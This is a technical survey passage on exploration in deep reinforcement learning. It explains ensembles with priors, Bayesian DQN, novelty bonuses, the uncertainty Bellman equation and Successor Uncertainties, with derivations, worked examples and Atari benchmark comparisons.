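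The agent can explore the route as long as some member of the ensemble overrates the next unexplored square. In an episode that follows this member, the agent goes there, and the data it collects can correct the estimate for that square while another member overrates the one after it. No network has to represent the whole route correctly from the start, which would be exponentially unlikely.

The method also worked where a table would be impractical. In one task, an agent must swing up a hanging pole and balance it. Moving the cart reduces the reward, and the agent gets positive reward only when the pole is balanced. Ensembles without priors, epsilon-greedy DQN and a leading continuous-control algorithm never achieved a positive total, but the ensemble with priors learned to balance the pole. However, it learned to stay still when β was small, and took longer to unlearn its priors when β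 was large.

### Uncertainty without an ensemble

Training 20 networks takes a lot of computation. *Efficient Exploration through Bayesian Deep Q-Networks* (Azizzadenesheli and Anandkumar, 2018) keeps one network and makes only its last layer Bayesian. In DQN, the last layer multiplies 512 learned features φ(s) by a vector of weights wₐ for each action. Bayesian Deep Q-Networks (BDQN) replace each wₐ with a normal distribution, using the same regression formulas as a linear bandit. From time to time the agent draws new weights and acts greedily on the resulting Q-values. The main extra computation is occasionally inverting a 512-by-512 matrix.

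BDQN scored higher than double DQN in all 15 Atari games tested, which did not include Montezuma's Revenge. Part of the gap comes from the random actions that double DQN kept taking. In Pong, double DQN scored 18.82 while learning, but with almost no random actions it scored 21, the same as BDQN.

The last layer can only measure uncertainty about features that the rest of the network has learned. If the network gives an unvisited state the same features as a familiar one, BDQN assigns both the same uncertainty. Its targets also use the average weights for the next state, as if that state's value were known. BDQN therefore assigns little uncertainty to an action that the agent has taken a thousand times, even if the action leads to a state of unknown value.

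In *Bayesian Neural Networks via Dirichlet Process Priors on the Data-Generating Distribution*, Vashishtha (2026) ran BDQN on a 20-by-20 deep-sea grid with ten random seeds, and it never found the treasure within 10,000 episodes. The ensemble with prior networks needed 5,210 episodes on average. Vashishtha's own method, DP-DQN, needed 602 with a single network. Before each episode, DP-DQN adds 50 invented transitions to the training data, with random states and actions and rewards between 0 and 1. Their weight falls as the agent meets outcomes it did not predict. Without the invented transitions, the agent never found the treasure.

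This comparison favours DP-DQN in two ways. The invented rewards are never negative and their maximum equals the real treasure's reward, so the agent starts out optimistic on the right scale, whereas the prior networks are random functions. DP-DQN also had a normalisation layer to stabilise training, which Vashishtha does not report for the other agents. Even so, the experiment shows that one network can explore deeply if something other than the observed rewards makes it optimistic.

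### Rewarding novelty

Other researchers kept an ordinary Q function and gave the agent extra reward for reaching unfamiliar states. Visit counts are little use when images rarely repeat, so Marc Bellemare and colleagues replaced them with a pseudo-count in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016).

They train a model that assigns a probability to each picture. Let ρ be the probability of a picture before the model trains on it once more, and ρ′ the probability just afterwards. If the model simply counted, with n sightings of this picture among m in total, then ρ = n/m and ρ′ = (n + 1)/(m + 1). Solving for n gives

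n = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ)

and this is the pseudo-count for any model. If one more look raises the probability from 0.02 to 0.03, the pseudo-count is about 2. If it only rises to 0.0205, the count is about 39, because the model had already learned most of what the picture could teach it. *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017) credits the method with substantial progress on Montezuma's Revenge.

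*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018) computes an exploration bonus without using probabilities. A fixed network with random weights turns each picture into a list of numbers, and a second network learns to predict them. The bonus is the prediction error, which tends to be large for pictures unlike those the second network has trained on. *HAC Explore* (2021) describes the method's results on Montezuma's Revenge and similar games as state of the art.

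However, the bonus can fade too early. *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) notes that the second network eventually generalises so well that its error disappears, and that the random network needs careful initialisation. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) draws the prediction targets from a normal distribution, which makes it possible to analyse how the bonus shrinks.

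### Why novelty is not uncertainty about value

A novelty bonus misdirects exploration in two cases because it depends on how images look rather than on what the agent has learned about reward. It draws the agent to a state that looks new even when the agent already knows what to do there, as in a familiar room painted another colour. It also gives the agent little reason to visit a state that looks almost the same as a familiar one but needs a different action.

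The difference can be enormous even in a linear bandit. If reward is a weighted sum of d features, about d well-chosen measurements are enough to estimate the weights. Osband and colleagues (2018) point out that an agent rewarded for novelty must cover the whole action space, and that getting within a distance ε of every point takes on the order of (1/ε)ᵈ measurements. For ten features and ε = 0.1, that is about ten billion measurements.

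On the chain, DQN learned much more slowly than the ensemble with priors, even when Osband and colleagues gave it a bonus based on the true number of visits to each state. This held for every bonus size they tried. They suggest that the cause is the same as in tabular methods, where separate bonuses overstate the uncertainty about a long sequence of steps.

Novelty bonuses still did well on Montezuma's Revenge, where Bootstrapped DQN had reached only 2% of the human score. Reaching new rooms is usually progress in that game, so the bonus substitutes for the missing rewards. In a building with a thousand different empty rooms and one that holds a prize, the same bonus would send the agent into the empty rooms even after it had learned that rooms of that kind never contain anything.

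## The uncertainty Bellman equation

Bayesian Deep Q-Networks do not account for uncertainty about the value of the next state. O'Donoghue and colleagues derived an equation that includes this uncertainty by carrying it back from later states to earlier ones, much as the Bellman equation carries back value. They measure uncertainty as the variance of a Q-value under the agent's posterior.

### Deriving the bound

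For a fixed policy, a Q-value is the mean reward plus the average Q-value at the next step:

Q(s, a) = μ(s, a) + Σ P(s′) π(a′) Q(s′, a′)

The sum runs over next states s′ and actions a′. P(s′) is the probability that s′ comes next, and π(a′) is the probability that the policy then takes a′. The agent knows neither μ nor P. If it drew both from its posterior, as PSRL does, and solved the equation, it would get a random Q-value. The aim is to bound the variance of that Q-value.

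O'Donoghue and colleagues assume that the agent never visits a state twice in one episode and that mean rewards lie between −Rmax and Rmax. Any task with a fixed horizon H can meet the first condition if each state counts as a new state at each step, which multiplies the number of states by H. The second condition means that no Q-value exceeds Qmax = H · Rmax in absolute value. The proof also needs the agent's beliefs about different states to be independent, and its beliefs about rewards to be independent of those about transitions. *Deep Model-Based Reinforcement Learning via Estimated Uncertainty and Conservative Policy Optimization* (Zhou, Li and Wang, 2019) states these conditions separately.

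Write P̄ for the expected value of P. The derivation has three steps:

1. The reward here is independent of the transitions and of everything that happens later, so the variance of Q is the variance of μ plus the variance of the sum.
2. The sum is an average of the terms (P/P̄) · Q(s′, a′), with weights P̄ · π. The variance of an average is at most the average of the variances.
3. P and Q(s′, a′) are independent, so the variance of their product is Var P times the mean square of Q(s′, a′), plus P̄² times Var Q(s′, a′). The mean square is at most Qmax².

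Together these give

Var Q(s, a) ≤ ν(s, a) + Σ P̄(s′) π(a′) Var Q(s′, a′)

ν(s, a) = Var μ(s, a) + Qmax² · Σ Var P(s′) / P̄(s′)

The term ν is the local uncertainty, which depends only on what the agent knows about this state and action. Replacing the inequality with an equals sign gives the uncertainty Bellman equation:

u(s, a) = ν(s, a) + Σ P̄(s′) π(a′) u(s′, a′)

This equation has exactly one solution, u, and u is never smaller than the true variance. The proof is by induction backwards from the end of the episode, where u and the true variance are both zero. If u is at least the true variance at one step, then the right-hand side of the equation is at least the right-hand side of the inequality, so u is also at least the true variance one step earlier.

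Suppose the agent knows everything about the four-state chain except the value of one action in state 4, and its estimate of that value has a variance of 4. Under a policy that walks right and takes that action, every local uncertainty on the way is zero, so moving right from state 1 also has u = 4. Under a policy that turns back at state 3, the same move has u = 0. The equation therefore measures uncertainty about the value of the agent's current policy, which may differ from uncertainty about the value of the best policy.

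### Adding variances or standard deviations

Many optimistic methods give each state and action its own bonus, proportional to a standard deviation, and add the bonuses along the agent's path. O'Donoghue and colleagues illustrate the problem with this approach using a small example. An agent that knows all the transitions chooses between two actions at the start of an episode. The first gives a single reward with variance σ² and ends the episode. The second leads through a chain of H states, each with an independent reward of variance σ²/H. The total reward has variance σ² either way.

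After n tries of each action, the agent's estimate of each mean total has variance σ²/n. The uncertainty Bellman equation gives exactly this answer for both actions, since the chain contributes H terms of σ²/(Hn). If the agent adds standard deviations instead, the first action gets a bonus of σ/√n and the second gets

H × σ/√(Hn) = √H × σ/√n

The second bonus is too large by a factor of √H. With H = 10, σ = 1 and n = 100, the bonuses are 0.10 and 0.32. Because bonuses shrink only with the square root of the number of tries, the agent must try the chain 1,000 times, ten times as often as the other action, to bring its bonus down to 0.10. Osband and Van Roy argue against optimism partly because of the same factor.

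O'Donoghue and colleagues simulated this problem with H = 10 and averaged the results over 500 random seeds. The single reward had a mean of 1 and the chain a mean total of 0. An agent using the uncertainty Bellman equation quickly settled on the first action. An agent with added bonuses took much longer and had much higher regret, even though the researchers had tuned the size of its bonus. The first agent also used a form of Thompson sampling, while the second was optimistic, with a bonus that included a factor of log t. The simulation therefore doesn't show how much of the gap came from the √H alone.

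### From visit counts to a neural network

In a table, the local uncertainty is easy to bound. With normally distributed rewards of variance σ² and Dirichlet beliefs about transitions, it is at most

(σ² + Qmax² × number of possible next states) / n

If H = 10, rewards lie between −1 and 1, and an action has four possible next states, the transition part is 400/n and the reward part is at most 1/n, so nearly all of the bound comes from the crude use of Qmax.

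Visit counts are of little use for images, so O'Donoghue and colleagues replace 1/n with φᵀΣ⁻¹φ, the measure of uncertainty from linear bandits. The features φ are the inputs to the last layer of a DQN, and each action has its own matrix Σ. The researchers argue that these features suit exploration better than raw novelty. A network trained to collect reward should learn to ignore a change of background but detect the small but important ball in Breakout. This argument is weakest before the agent has found any reward, when the network has had little signal about which details matter.

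The network gets a second head that predicts u for each action. At each step, the training target for this head is

φᵀΣ⁻¹φ + γ² u(s′, a′)

where a′ is the action the agent takes next. The discount factor appears squared because multiplying a random quantity by γ multiplies its variance by γ². Training the second head leaves the shared layers unchanged, so it can't disturb the Q-values, and the extra work slows the program by only about 10%.

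To act, the agent draws an independent standard normal number ζ for each action and takes the action with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + β ζ √u(s, a)

where β sets the amount of exploration. Unlike Bootstrapped DQN, the agent draws afresh at every step, so it may set out for a distant state and then turn back. Janz and colleagues later proved that correct variances alone are not enough for efficient exploration.

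O'Donoghue and colleagues say that the deep version is "firmly in the territory of heuristic". The theorem doesn't guarantee that u is an upper bound in Atari games, because the games can return to earlier states and the agent's policy keeps changing. The network also only approximates the local uncertainty and the solution of the equation, and the method doesn't account for uncertainty about the features.

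### Results on Atari

They trained four agents on 57 games for 200 million frames, with three random seeds per game. One was an ordinary DQN with epsilon-greedy exploration. Another added a bonus of 0.1 × √(φᵀΣ⁻¹φ) to each reward, and also kept the epsilon-greedy actions. The other two used the uncertainty Bellman equation, one passing uncertainty back a single step per update and the other 150 steps. All four updated their Q-values one step at a time. The scores are human-normalised:

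| Agent | Median | Mean | Games above human level |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 79% | 689% | 21 |
| DQN with added bonus | 77% | 473% | 24 |
| Uncertainty Bellman equation, 1 step | 95% | 776% | 26 |
| Uncertainty Bellman equation, 150 steps | 126% | 440% | 35 |

The 150-step agent has the highest median but the lowest mean. Its mean is lowest because of the game Atlantis, where DQN scored about 28,700% and the 150-step agent about 6,900%. Without Atlantis, the means are 189% for DQN and 325% for the 150-step agent.

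O'Donoghue and colleagues report that their method improves on DQN in 51 of the 57 games. By the scores they list, the 150-step agent beat DQN in 49 games, tied in two and did worse in six. It also scored higher than Bootstrapped DQN in 27 of 48 games, although Bootstrapped DQN builds on the stronger double DQN.

Comparing the one-step agent with the agent with added bonuses is the best test of the √H argument, since both start from the same local uncertainty. The one-step agent's median of 95%, against 77% for the bonus agent, supports adding variances, but the bonus agent's random actions may explain some of the difference. The further rise to 126% suggests that one-step updates carry uncertainty back too slowly.

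In Montezuma's Revenge, the one-step agent scored about 500 points after 200 million frames, enough to pick up the first key and enter the second room. The 150-step agent scored almost nothing over the same number of frames. O'Donoghue and colleagues then ran the game for 500 million frames with β raised from 0.01 to 0.016, and the 150-step agent reached about 3,000 points, far more than Bootstrapped DQN. Because this run was longer and β was chosen for this game, the score isn't directly comparable with the results in the table.

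### Tightening the bound

The bound is exact in the two-action example, but elsewhere it can be far too high. Zhou and colleagues reduced the excess by replacing Qmax with the posterior mean values of the next states. Suppose an action leads to one of two states, with mean values of 5 and 6, and the agent's belief about the probabilities is Dirichlet(50, 50). Each probability then has a variance of about 0.0025. If Qmax is 10, the original formula gives a local uncertainty of 10² × 2 × 0.0025/0.5, or about 1. Zhou and colleagues' formula gives (6 − 5)² × 0.0025 = 0.0025, because the values of the two states differ by only 1. The corresponding standard deviations are about 1 and 0.05.

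Their version can still overestimate the variance, because the second step of the derivation replaces the variance of the average with the average of the variances. In the earlier example with 100 equally likely next states, each state's value has a variance of 0.01, but the action's value has a variance of 0.0001. Both versions of the equation give 0.01 for the action, which makes the standard deviation ten times too large. They remove the excess that builds up along a chain of steps, but not the excess from averaging over many next states.

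Luis, Bottero and colleagues (2023), in *Model-Based Uncertainty in Value Functions*, removed this excess too. They kept the form of the equation and changed the local term so that the solution equals the true variance. Let V(s′) be the value of the next state under the policy and V̄(s′) its posterior mean. The new local term is

(variance of V̄(s′) when s′ follows P̄) − (average, over possible MDPs, of the variance of V(s′) when s′ follows P)

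The second part measures how much the next state's value varies by chance within a single MDP. More data would not remove that variation, so the formula subtracts it. If all the mean values are equal in the example with 100 states, the first part is 0 and the second is 0.0099, so the local term is −0.0099. Adding the average variance of the next states, 0.01, gives the correct variance of 0.0001.

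The local uncertainty in the exact equation is sometimes negative. Luis and colleagues give a small example with two unknown probabilities in which the true variance is 15.7 and the bound from Zhou and colleagues is 21.3, which is about 36% too high as a variance, or 16% as a standard deviation. The bound equals the true variance when the policy and all the possible environments are deterministic.

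The exact result still assumes independent beliefs and no repeated states. Dirichlet beliefs allow transitions back to earlier states, which can make the computed variance negative. Luis and colleagues prevent this by setting a minimum for the local term. With a minimum of zero, the solution lies between the true variance and the earlier bound whenever the assumptions hold.

### Does a tighter bound help exploration?

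Luis and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Markou and Rasmussen, which found that the original bound was loose and increased regret in small environments. For their own tests, Luis and colleagues built optimistic agents that add a multiple of the estimated standard deviation to the mean Q-value. In the deep-sea problem, over 1,000 episodes and five seeds, the agent with the exact equation learned faster and had lower regret than one with the bound from Zhou and colleagues, and both learned faster than PSRL.

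The next experiment used a building of seven rooms, where moves sometimes fail and a large reward is in the rightmost room. The agent can return to earlier squares, which breaks the assumption that no state repeats within an episode. Over 5,000 episodes and ten seeds, the exact equation again gave the lowest regret, well below that of PSRL.

These results weaken the 2017 case against optimism, which concerned bonuses set separately for each state. In the deep-sea comparison, however, Luis and colleagues counted every observed transition as many times as the grid had rows, for all the methods, to speed up learning. PSRL therefore sampled from a narrower posterior than its data justified, and its regret theorems don't cover that case.

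The exact equation proved hard to use with neural networks. Luis, Bottero and colleagues (2023), in *Model-Based Epistemic Variance of Values for Risk-Aware Policy Optimization*, found that even the positive part of the local term was often only about 0.001, too small for a network to learn from easily. The term depends on how much the average value function changes between the next states that different models predict. If that function is nearly the same across those states, the term is tiny, even when the networks in an ensemble disagree strongly about the value.

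They therefore went back to an upper bound and used the variance of the ensemble's Q-values as the local term. This counts uncertainty repeatedly, because each Q-value already includes the uncertainty of later steps. If the ensemble's variance were the same everywhere and γ were 0.99, the equation's solution would be about 49 times that variance. A smaller multiplier on the bonus can correct the excess if it is constant, but not if it differs between states.

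The new agent, QU-SAC, did best in four of six simulated control tasks with rare rewards and a penalty for each movement. In one of them, swinging up a pendulum, the agent did not learn reliably using the spread of the ensemble alone, but it did after passing that spread back through the equation. Luis and colleagues reversed the sign of the bonus to make the agent pessimistic when it learned from fixed data and could not explore. This version averaged 70.2 over 12 datasets, compared with 79.3 for CBOP, the best method in their comparison.

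Researchers still use the recursion. *Mind Dreamer* (2026) applies the same γ² discount to the uncertainty of paths through a chosen intermediate state. *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (2026) describes practical difficulties in propagating uncertainty reliably through deep networks.

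## Successor Uncertainties

The uncertainty Bellman equation gives every Q-value its own variance. Janz and colleagues proved that an agent that explores by sampling Q-values can have exactly the right variances and still do no better than one that picks actions uniformly at random, because its Q-values lack correlations. When a sample makes the first step of a long route look good, it should usually make the second step look good too, or the agent will turn back. Their method, Successor Uncertainties, gets these correlations from a prediction of where the agent will go.

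### A tree with shuffled labels

Successor Uncertainties uses the binary tree from the earlier coin-tossing example as its test environment. In each state, UP leads to the next state and DOWN ends the episode. In a tree of size L, the agent earns the reward of 1 only if it moves UP L times in a row.

The agent sees only two labels, a₁ and a₂. When Janz and colleagues create a tree, they choose at random which label means UP in each state, and this assignment then stays fixed. The input to the network is a one-hot code, a list of zeros with a single 1 whose position identifies the state. Learning the correct label in one state therefore doesn't help the agent predict the correct label in the next.

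### Why correct variances are not enough

Suppose the agent draws a Q function before each episode and always takes the action with the highest drawn value. Proposition 1 makes two assumptions about the draws:

- The Q-values of different state-action pairs are independent.
- In each state, the distributions of all the actions' Q-values are symmetric around the same number c.

The second assumption fits an agent that has never seen a reward, because its average estimates are all equal. Under the proposition's assumptions, the agent carries out any given sequence of L actions with probability at most 2 to the power −L.

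To prove it, take one state and one action a. Reflect every drawn Q-value in that state around c, so that a value x becomes 2c − x. Because the values are independent and symmetric, the reflected values have the same joint distribution as the originals. The reflection turns every draw in which a has the highest value into one in which a has the lowest, so these two events are equally likely. They can't both happen, so each has probability at most 1/2. Draws in different states are independent, so the probabilities multiply along the sequence.

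This proof does not depend on the variances. Suppose the standard deviation is 100 for the value of UP and 1 for the value of DOWN. Half of the draws for UP are above c and half are below, mostly by a large amount, so posterior sampling still chooses UP only half the time. An optimistic agent would choose UP every time, because a larger variance gives it a larger bonus. Janz and colleagues accept that correct variances are useful for optimism, and their result concerns only posterior sampling.

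The agent that O'Donoghue and colleagues ran on Atari satisfies the first assumption exactly, because it adds independent noise to each action's value at every step. Keeping the same noise for a whole episode would not help it in the tree, since it never visits a state twice in one episode.

A reviewer of the paper by Janz and colleagues objected that neural networks almost never produce independent Q-values, because nearby states share features. The objection does not apply to the agent of O'Donoghue and colleagues, which adds independent noise to the network's output. It is stronger for Bayesian Deep Q-Networks (BDQN), where all states share the same random weights. Proposition 1 does not strictly cover BDQN, and Janz and colleagues say only that BDQN may have a similar problem.

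Another way to break the symmetry is to start with estimates that are too high. Suppose every Q-value in the tree starts at 2, which is higher than the return of any episode. The agent tries DOWN in the first state, receives 0 and lowers that estimate. UP now has the higher average, so the symmetry is gone and the proposition no longer applies. This works in a table, and optimistic Q-learning depends on it. Janz and colleagues reply that in a neural network, lowering one estimate tends to lower others, including those for actions the agent has never tried, so the initial optimism can soon disappear. This is an observation about networks, not a theorem. Vashishtha's DP-DQN uses invented rewards to counter the problem.

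### Matching policies

O'Donoghue and colleagues argued that good exploration requires propagation of uncertainty, meaning that the mean and variance of a Q-value agree with those of the reward and Q-values that follow it. Proposition 1 shows that such agreement is not sufficient for posterior sampling, because even independent Q-values can have variances that agree in this way. Proposition 2 shows that it is not necessary either.

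The reason is that a greedy agent responds only to the order of the Q-values in each state. Take any distribution over Q functions that propagates uncertainty, and double every Q-value in every draw. The agent takes exactly the same actions as before, but every variance is four times as large and no longer agrees with the agent's beliefs about the environment. (Janz and colleagues give a more complicated proof with independent noise in each state. It reproduces the probability of each action in each state but loses the correlations between states, so the doubling argument is safer.)

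They propose a different requirement, posterior sampling policy matching. Fix a reference policy π and a belief about the environment, and imagine the following procedure:

1. Draw an MDP from the belief.
2. Compute the Q-values of π in that MDP.
3. Find the policy that is greedy for those Q-values.

Repeating this gives a probability for every complete policy. A distribution over Q functions matches if acting greedily with respect to Q functions sampled from it gives every policy the same probability as before.

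These are probabilities of complete policies, so matching the probability of each action in each state is not enough. Suppose that in a tree of size 2, the belief produces "UP, UP" half the time and "DOWN, DOWN" otherwise. A model that draws each state's action independently can match the belief's probability of 1/2 for UP in each state, but it produces "UP, UP" only a quarter of the time.

The same reviewer doubted that Proposition 2 has much practical meaning, because being able to rescale a good distribution doesn't show that an agent can ignore propagation while its beliefs change with new data. The reviewer also noted that policy matching is weaker than PSRL, which finds the optimal policy for the MDP it draws, whereas the procedure above only improves on π by one step. Both points are fair. Proposition 2 does little to justify Successor Uncertainties, which propagates uncertainty anyway,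 and the case for the method depends mainly on Proposition 1.

### Predicting future visits

A Q-value combines two kinds of information, where the agent will go and how much reward it will find there. Dayan (1993), in *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning*, introduced a way to learn the first kind separately. The successor representation of a state s lists, for each state s′, the expected number of future visits to s′ when the agent starts in s and follows a given policy, with later visits discounted:

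M(s, s′) = E[ number of visits to s′, with a visit after t steps counting as γᵗ ]

In the three-square corridor, an agent that starts at the top and always moves down visits the top, middle and bottom squares at steps 0, 1 and 2. With γ = 0.9, its successor representation is 1, 0.9 and 0.81. Leaving the bottom square gives a reward of 1, so the value of the top square is 0.81 × 1 = 0.81. If the reward rises to 2, the value immediately becomes 1.62, whereas ordinary Q-learning would have to carry the change back one square at a time.

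An agent can learn these expected visit counts by temporal-difference learning, because the count for s′ starting from s is the current visit (1 if s = s′, 0 otherwise) plus γ times the count expected from the next state. The update is the usual one for values, with this 1 or 0 in place of the reward.

With images there are too many states to list, so successor features count features instead. Let φ(s, a) be a vector of d features for taking action a in state s. The successor features are

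ψ(s, a) = E[ φ₀ + γφ₁ + γ²φ₂ + … ]

where φ₀ = φ(s, a) and φ₁, φ₂ and so on are the features the agent meets later under the policy π. Suppose the expected reward is always φᵀw for some vector of weights w. Then

Q(s, a) = E[ φ₀ᵀw + γφ₁ᵀw + γ²φ₂ᵀw + … ] = ψ(s, a)ᵀw

because w is the same in every term and can come outside the average. All the Q-values of the policy therefore depend on the same d weights.

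### One set of weights for every Q-value

Successor Uncertainties treats ψ as known and w as uncertain. The agent estimates w by Bayesian linear regression of rewards on features. Before seeing any data, it gives each weight an independent normal distribution with mean 0 and variance θ. If the noise in each reward has variance β, the posterior for w is normal with covariance

Σ_w = (I/θ + (φ₁φ₁ᵀ + φ₂φ₂ᵀ + …)/β)⁻¹

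where φ₁, φ₂ and so on are now the features of the actions the agent has taken. This is the regression from linear bandits, applied to immediate rewards. (Σ_w takes the place of Σ⁻¹ in the bandit formulas.)

Let μ be the posterior mean of w, and put the successor features of every state and action into the rows of a matrix Ψ. Since Q = Ψw, the Q-values are jointly normal:

Q ~ N(Ψμ, ΨΣ_wΨᵀ)

The matrix ΨΣ_wΨᵀ has the variances of the Q-values on its diagonal and their covariances elsewhere. The covariance of Q(s, a) and Q(s′, a′) is ψ(s, a)ᵀΣ_wψ(s′, a′). Two Q-values vary together if they depend on the same uncertain rewards.

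The agent never has to build this matrix, which would have a row and a column for every state-action pair. It draws one w before each episode and in each state takes the action with the highest ψ(s, a)ᵀw. Using the same w for every pair produces all the correlations.

### A worked tree

Take a tree with three levels and no discounting. Write U₁, U₂ and U₃ for UP at each level, and D₁, D₂ and D₃ for DOWN. Each action has its own feature, so w is simply the list of the six mean rewards. Suppose these are independent, with mean 0 and variance v, and that the reference policy chooses UP or DOWN with equal probability. Then

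Q(U₂) = r(U₂) + ½r(U₃) + ½r(D₃)

Q(D₂) = r(D₂)

Q(U₁) = r(U₁) + ½Q(U₂) + ½Q(D₂)

Q(U₂) has variance v + v/4 + v/4 = 1.5v, and Q(D₂) has variance v. Q(U₁) contains half of each, so its covariance is 0.75v with Q(U₂) and 0.5v with Q(D₂). A draw with a high Q(U₁) therefore tends to have a high Q(U₂) and, to a lesser extent, a high Q(D₂). If the agent goes UP at the first level, it is more likely than not to go UP again.

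The effect here is small. The advantages of UP over DOWN at the first two levels have a correlation of only about 0.10, which raises the probability of a second UP from 50% to about 53%. It becomes much larger once the agent has explored part of the tree. Suppose the agent knows that the first five rewards are 0 but has never tried U₃, and call its drawn reward x. Then

Q(U₃) = x, Q(U₂) = x/2, Q(U₁) = x/4

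and every DOWN is worth 0. If x is positive, UP is best at all three levels, so the agent reaches the untried action in half of its episodes. An agent that draws the three values independently, with the same variances as here, goes UP three times in a row with probability 1/8. Both models propagate uncertainty correctly, and only the correlations differ. With 20 levels, the probabilities would be 1/2 and about one in a million.

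In a deep tree, however, halving the value at each level soon makes it tiny, and a little remaining uncertainty about the other rewards can hide it. The actual algorithm replaces the uniform reference policy with the average of the greedy policies for its own draws. If that policy goes UP 90% of the time, Q(U₁) is 0.81x instead of 0.25x. Each success in reaching the unexplored part of the tree can therefore make the next one easier.

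### Why UP tends to follow UP

Proposition 3 covers trees of any size. It assumes one feature per state and action, a uniform reference policy with correctly learned successor features, and an agent that has so far chosen its actions by coin toss. Under these assumptions, if the agent has visited a state N times and a draw favours UP in all the earlier states, the draw also favours UP in that state with probability above 1/2. This can fail if the past coin tosses were unusual, but the probability of that falls exponentially with N.

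The Q-value of an earlier UP action includes equal fractions of this state's Q(UP) and Q(DOWN). Its covariance with each is that fraction times the variance of that Q-value. So it covaries more with Q(UP) than with Q(DOWN) whenever Q(UP) has the larger variance.

It usually does, because DOWN ends the episode and depends on only one uncertain reward. Suppose the agent has taken UP here N₁ times, and at least one more choice follows. The reward for UP has a variance of about β/N₁. The two actions in the next state share those N₁ visits between them, so the variances of their rewards add up to at least 4β/N₁. Each of these rewards enters Q(UP) with a factor of ½, which multiplies its variance by ¼, so together they add at least β/N₁. The total for UP is at least 2β/N₁, compared with β/(N − N₁) for DOWN. UP therefore has the larger variance unless the agent has taken it in more than two thirds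 of its visits. After 100 visits with a fair coin, the chance of that is below 0.1%. (The appendix by Janz and colleagues multiplies these variances by ½ instead of ¼, so its constants are wrong, but the conclusion survives.)

The remaining step is to get from covariances to probabilities. For each state, define the difference as the drawn Q(UP) minus the drawn Q(DOWN). Each earlier difference is a positive multiple of the current state's difference plus a term independent of it. The earlier differences are therefore more likely to all be positive when the current one is positive than when it is negative and of the same size. By Bayes' rule, if all the earlier differences in a draw are positive, the current one is more likely to be positive than negative.

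The draws therefore tend to lead the agent towards the furthest state it has visited. Janz and colleagues compare this with Go-Explore, an algorithm designed to return to the furthest states it has discovered and explore from there.

### Training the network

With images, the agent has to learn the features as well. One network outputs φ and ψ for each action, and a vector of weights ŵ converts φ into a predicted reward and ψ into a predicted Q-value. Training minimises the sum of three losses for each stored transition from s to s′ with reward r:

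- **Successor features:** ‖ψ(s, a) − φ(s, a) − γψ(s′, a′)‖²
- **Reward:** (φ(s, a)ᵀŵ − r)²
- **Q-value:** (ψ(s, a)ᵀŵ − r − γψ(s′, a′)ᵀŵ)²

The terms for the next state serve as fixed targets. The third loss, on the Q-values, would add nothing if the first two were zero for every transition, but a real network never achieves this, and Janz and colleagues found that including the third loss improved performance. They also keep all features non-negative and scale each φ to length 1, which gives the three losses similar sizes, so the losses don't need weights.

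The complete algorithm repeats these steps:

1. Before an episode, the agent draws w from a normal distribution with mean ŵ and covariance Σ_w.
2. In each state, it takes the action with the highest ψ(s, a)ᵀw and stores the result.
3. As it goes, it trains the network on random batches of stored transitions. To choose a′ for the targets, it makes a new draw of w and takes the best action in s′ for that draw.
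4. After the episode, it recomputes Σ_w to include the new data.

Step 3 produces the reference policy described above because the targets average over many draws. The Bayesian regression provides only the uncertainty, while the average Q-values come from the network.

### Results on the tree and the chain

Janz and colleagues ran each method five times on each tree, for up to 5,000 episodes per run. BDQN and the uncertainty Bellman equation did no better than random actions with any settings. Successor Uncertainties and Bootstrapped DQN both solved large trees. Proposition 1 does not apply to Bootstrapped DQN because each of its networks holds a complete Q function. But Bootstrapped DQN needed 250 training steps per episode to get close to the performance that Successor Uncertainties reached with 10, which is about 25 times as much computation.

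Successor Uncertainties used only 20 features in these tests. A tree with 100 levels has 200 state-action pairs, so many pairs had to share features. The method still worked, even though Proposition 3's assumption of one feature per pair did not hold.

Janz and colleagues also tested Successor Uncertainties on the deep-sea chain that Osband and colleagues had used to test ensembles with prior networks. Learning time grew roughly as L^2.5, where L is the length of the chain, compared with L^3 for the ensemble. Doubling the length multiplies learning time by about 5.7 for Successor Uncertainties and by 8 for the ensemble. The fitted curve gives about 11,000 episodes for a chain of length 100. The exponent 2.5 was fitted to experimental results and is not backed by a theorem. Janz and colleagues took the ensemble's curve from the earlier paper and did not run the two methods side by side. They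 stopped at length 160 because the one-hot inputs used too much memory.

### Tied actions

BDQN had done well on earlier tests that closely resembled the tree. Janz and colleagues traced this to tied actions, meaning that the same action label is correct in every state. BDQN draws one weight vector for each label and uses it in every state. If all the features are positive, a high draw of the weights for a₁ raises the value of a₁ in every state. The resulting correlations link uses of the same label, not the steps of a route. When a₁ always means UP, the correct route repeats one label, so the correlations link its steps too.

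Proposition 5 makes this precise for BDQN with d positive features, when it draws its weights from its prior before each episode and learns nothing. With probability 2⁻ᵈ, every weight for UP is larger than the corresponding weight for DOWN, and the agent then goes UP in every state. This probability doesn't depend on the size of the tree. With one feature it is 1/2, so the median number of episodes needed is one, even for a tree with a thousand levels. With ten features the median is at most about 710 episodes, while the number needed with coin tossing doubles with every level. Janz and colleagues prove a similar result for ReLU features, which can also be zero.

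An agent can therefore pass a test with tied actions while ignoring the state. Moerland and colleagues had already shuffled the actions in their chain, and later authors have done the same. *Efficient Exploration via Epistemic-Risk-Seeking Policy Optimization* (2023) varies the meaning of the actions in its deep-sea test so that an agent can't succeed by repeating one of them.

### Atari

Janz and colleagues trained the agent on 49 Atari games for 200 million frames with three random seeds, and took the other agents' scores from earlier publications. The percentages are human-normalised.

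| Agent | Lower quartile | Median | Games above human level | Games in which Successor Uncertainties scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successor Uncertainties | 106% | 209% | 38 | – |
| Bootstrapped DQN | 76% | 160% | 33 | 36 |
| Uncertainty Bellman equation | 38% | 107% | 25 | 43 |
| DQN | 50% | 100% | 24 | 42 |

The scores listed for the uncertainty Bellman equation appear to come from its one-step version, which scored close to the listed 499 points in Montezuma's Revenge. Successor Uncertainties also uses one-step updates, so the comparison is like for like, but it leaves out the stronger 150-step version.

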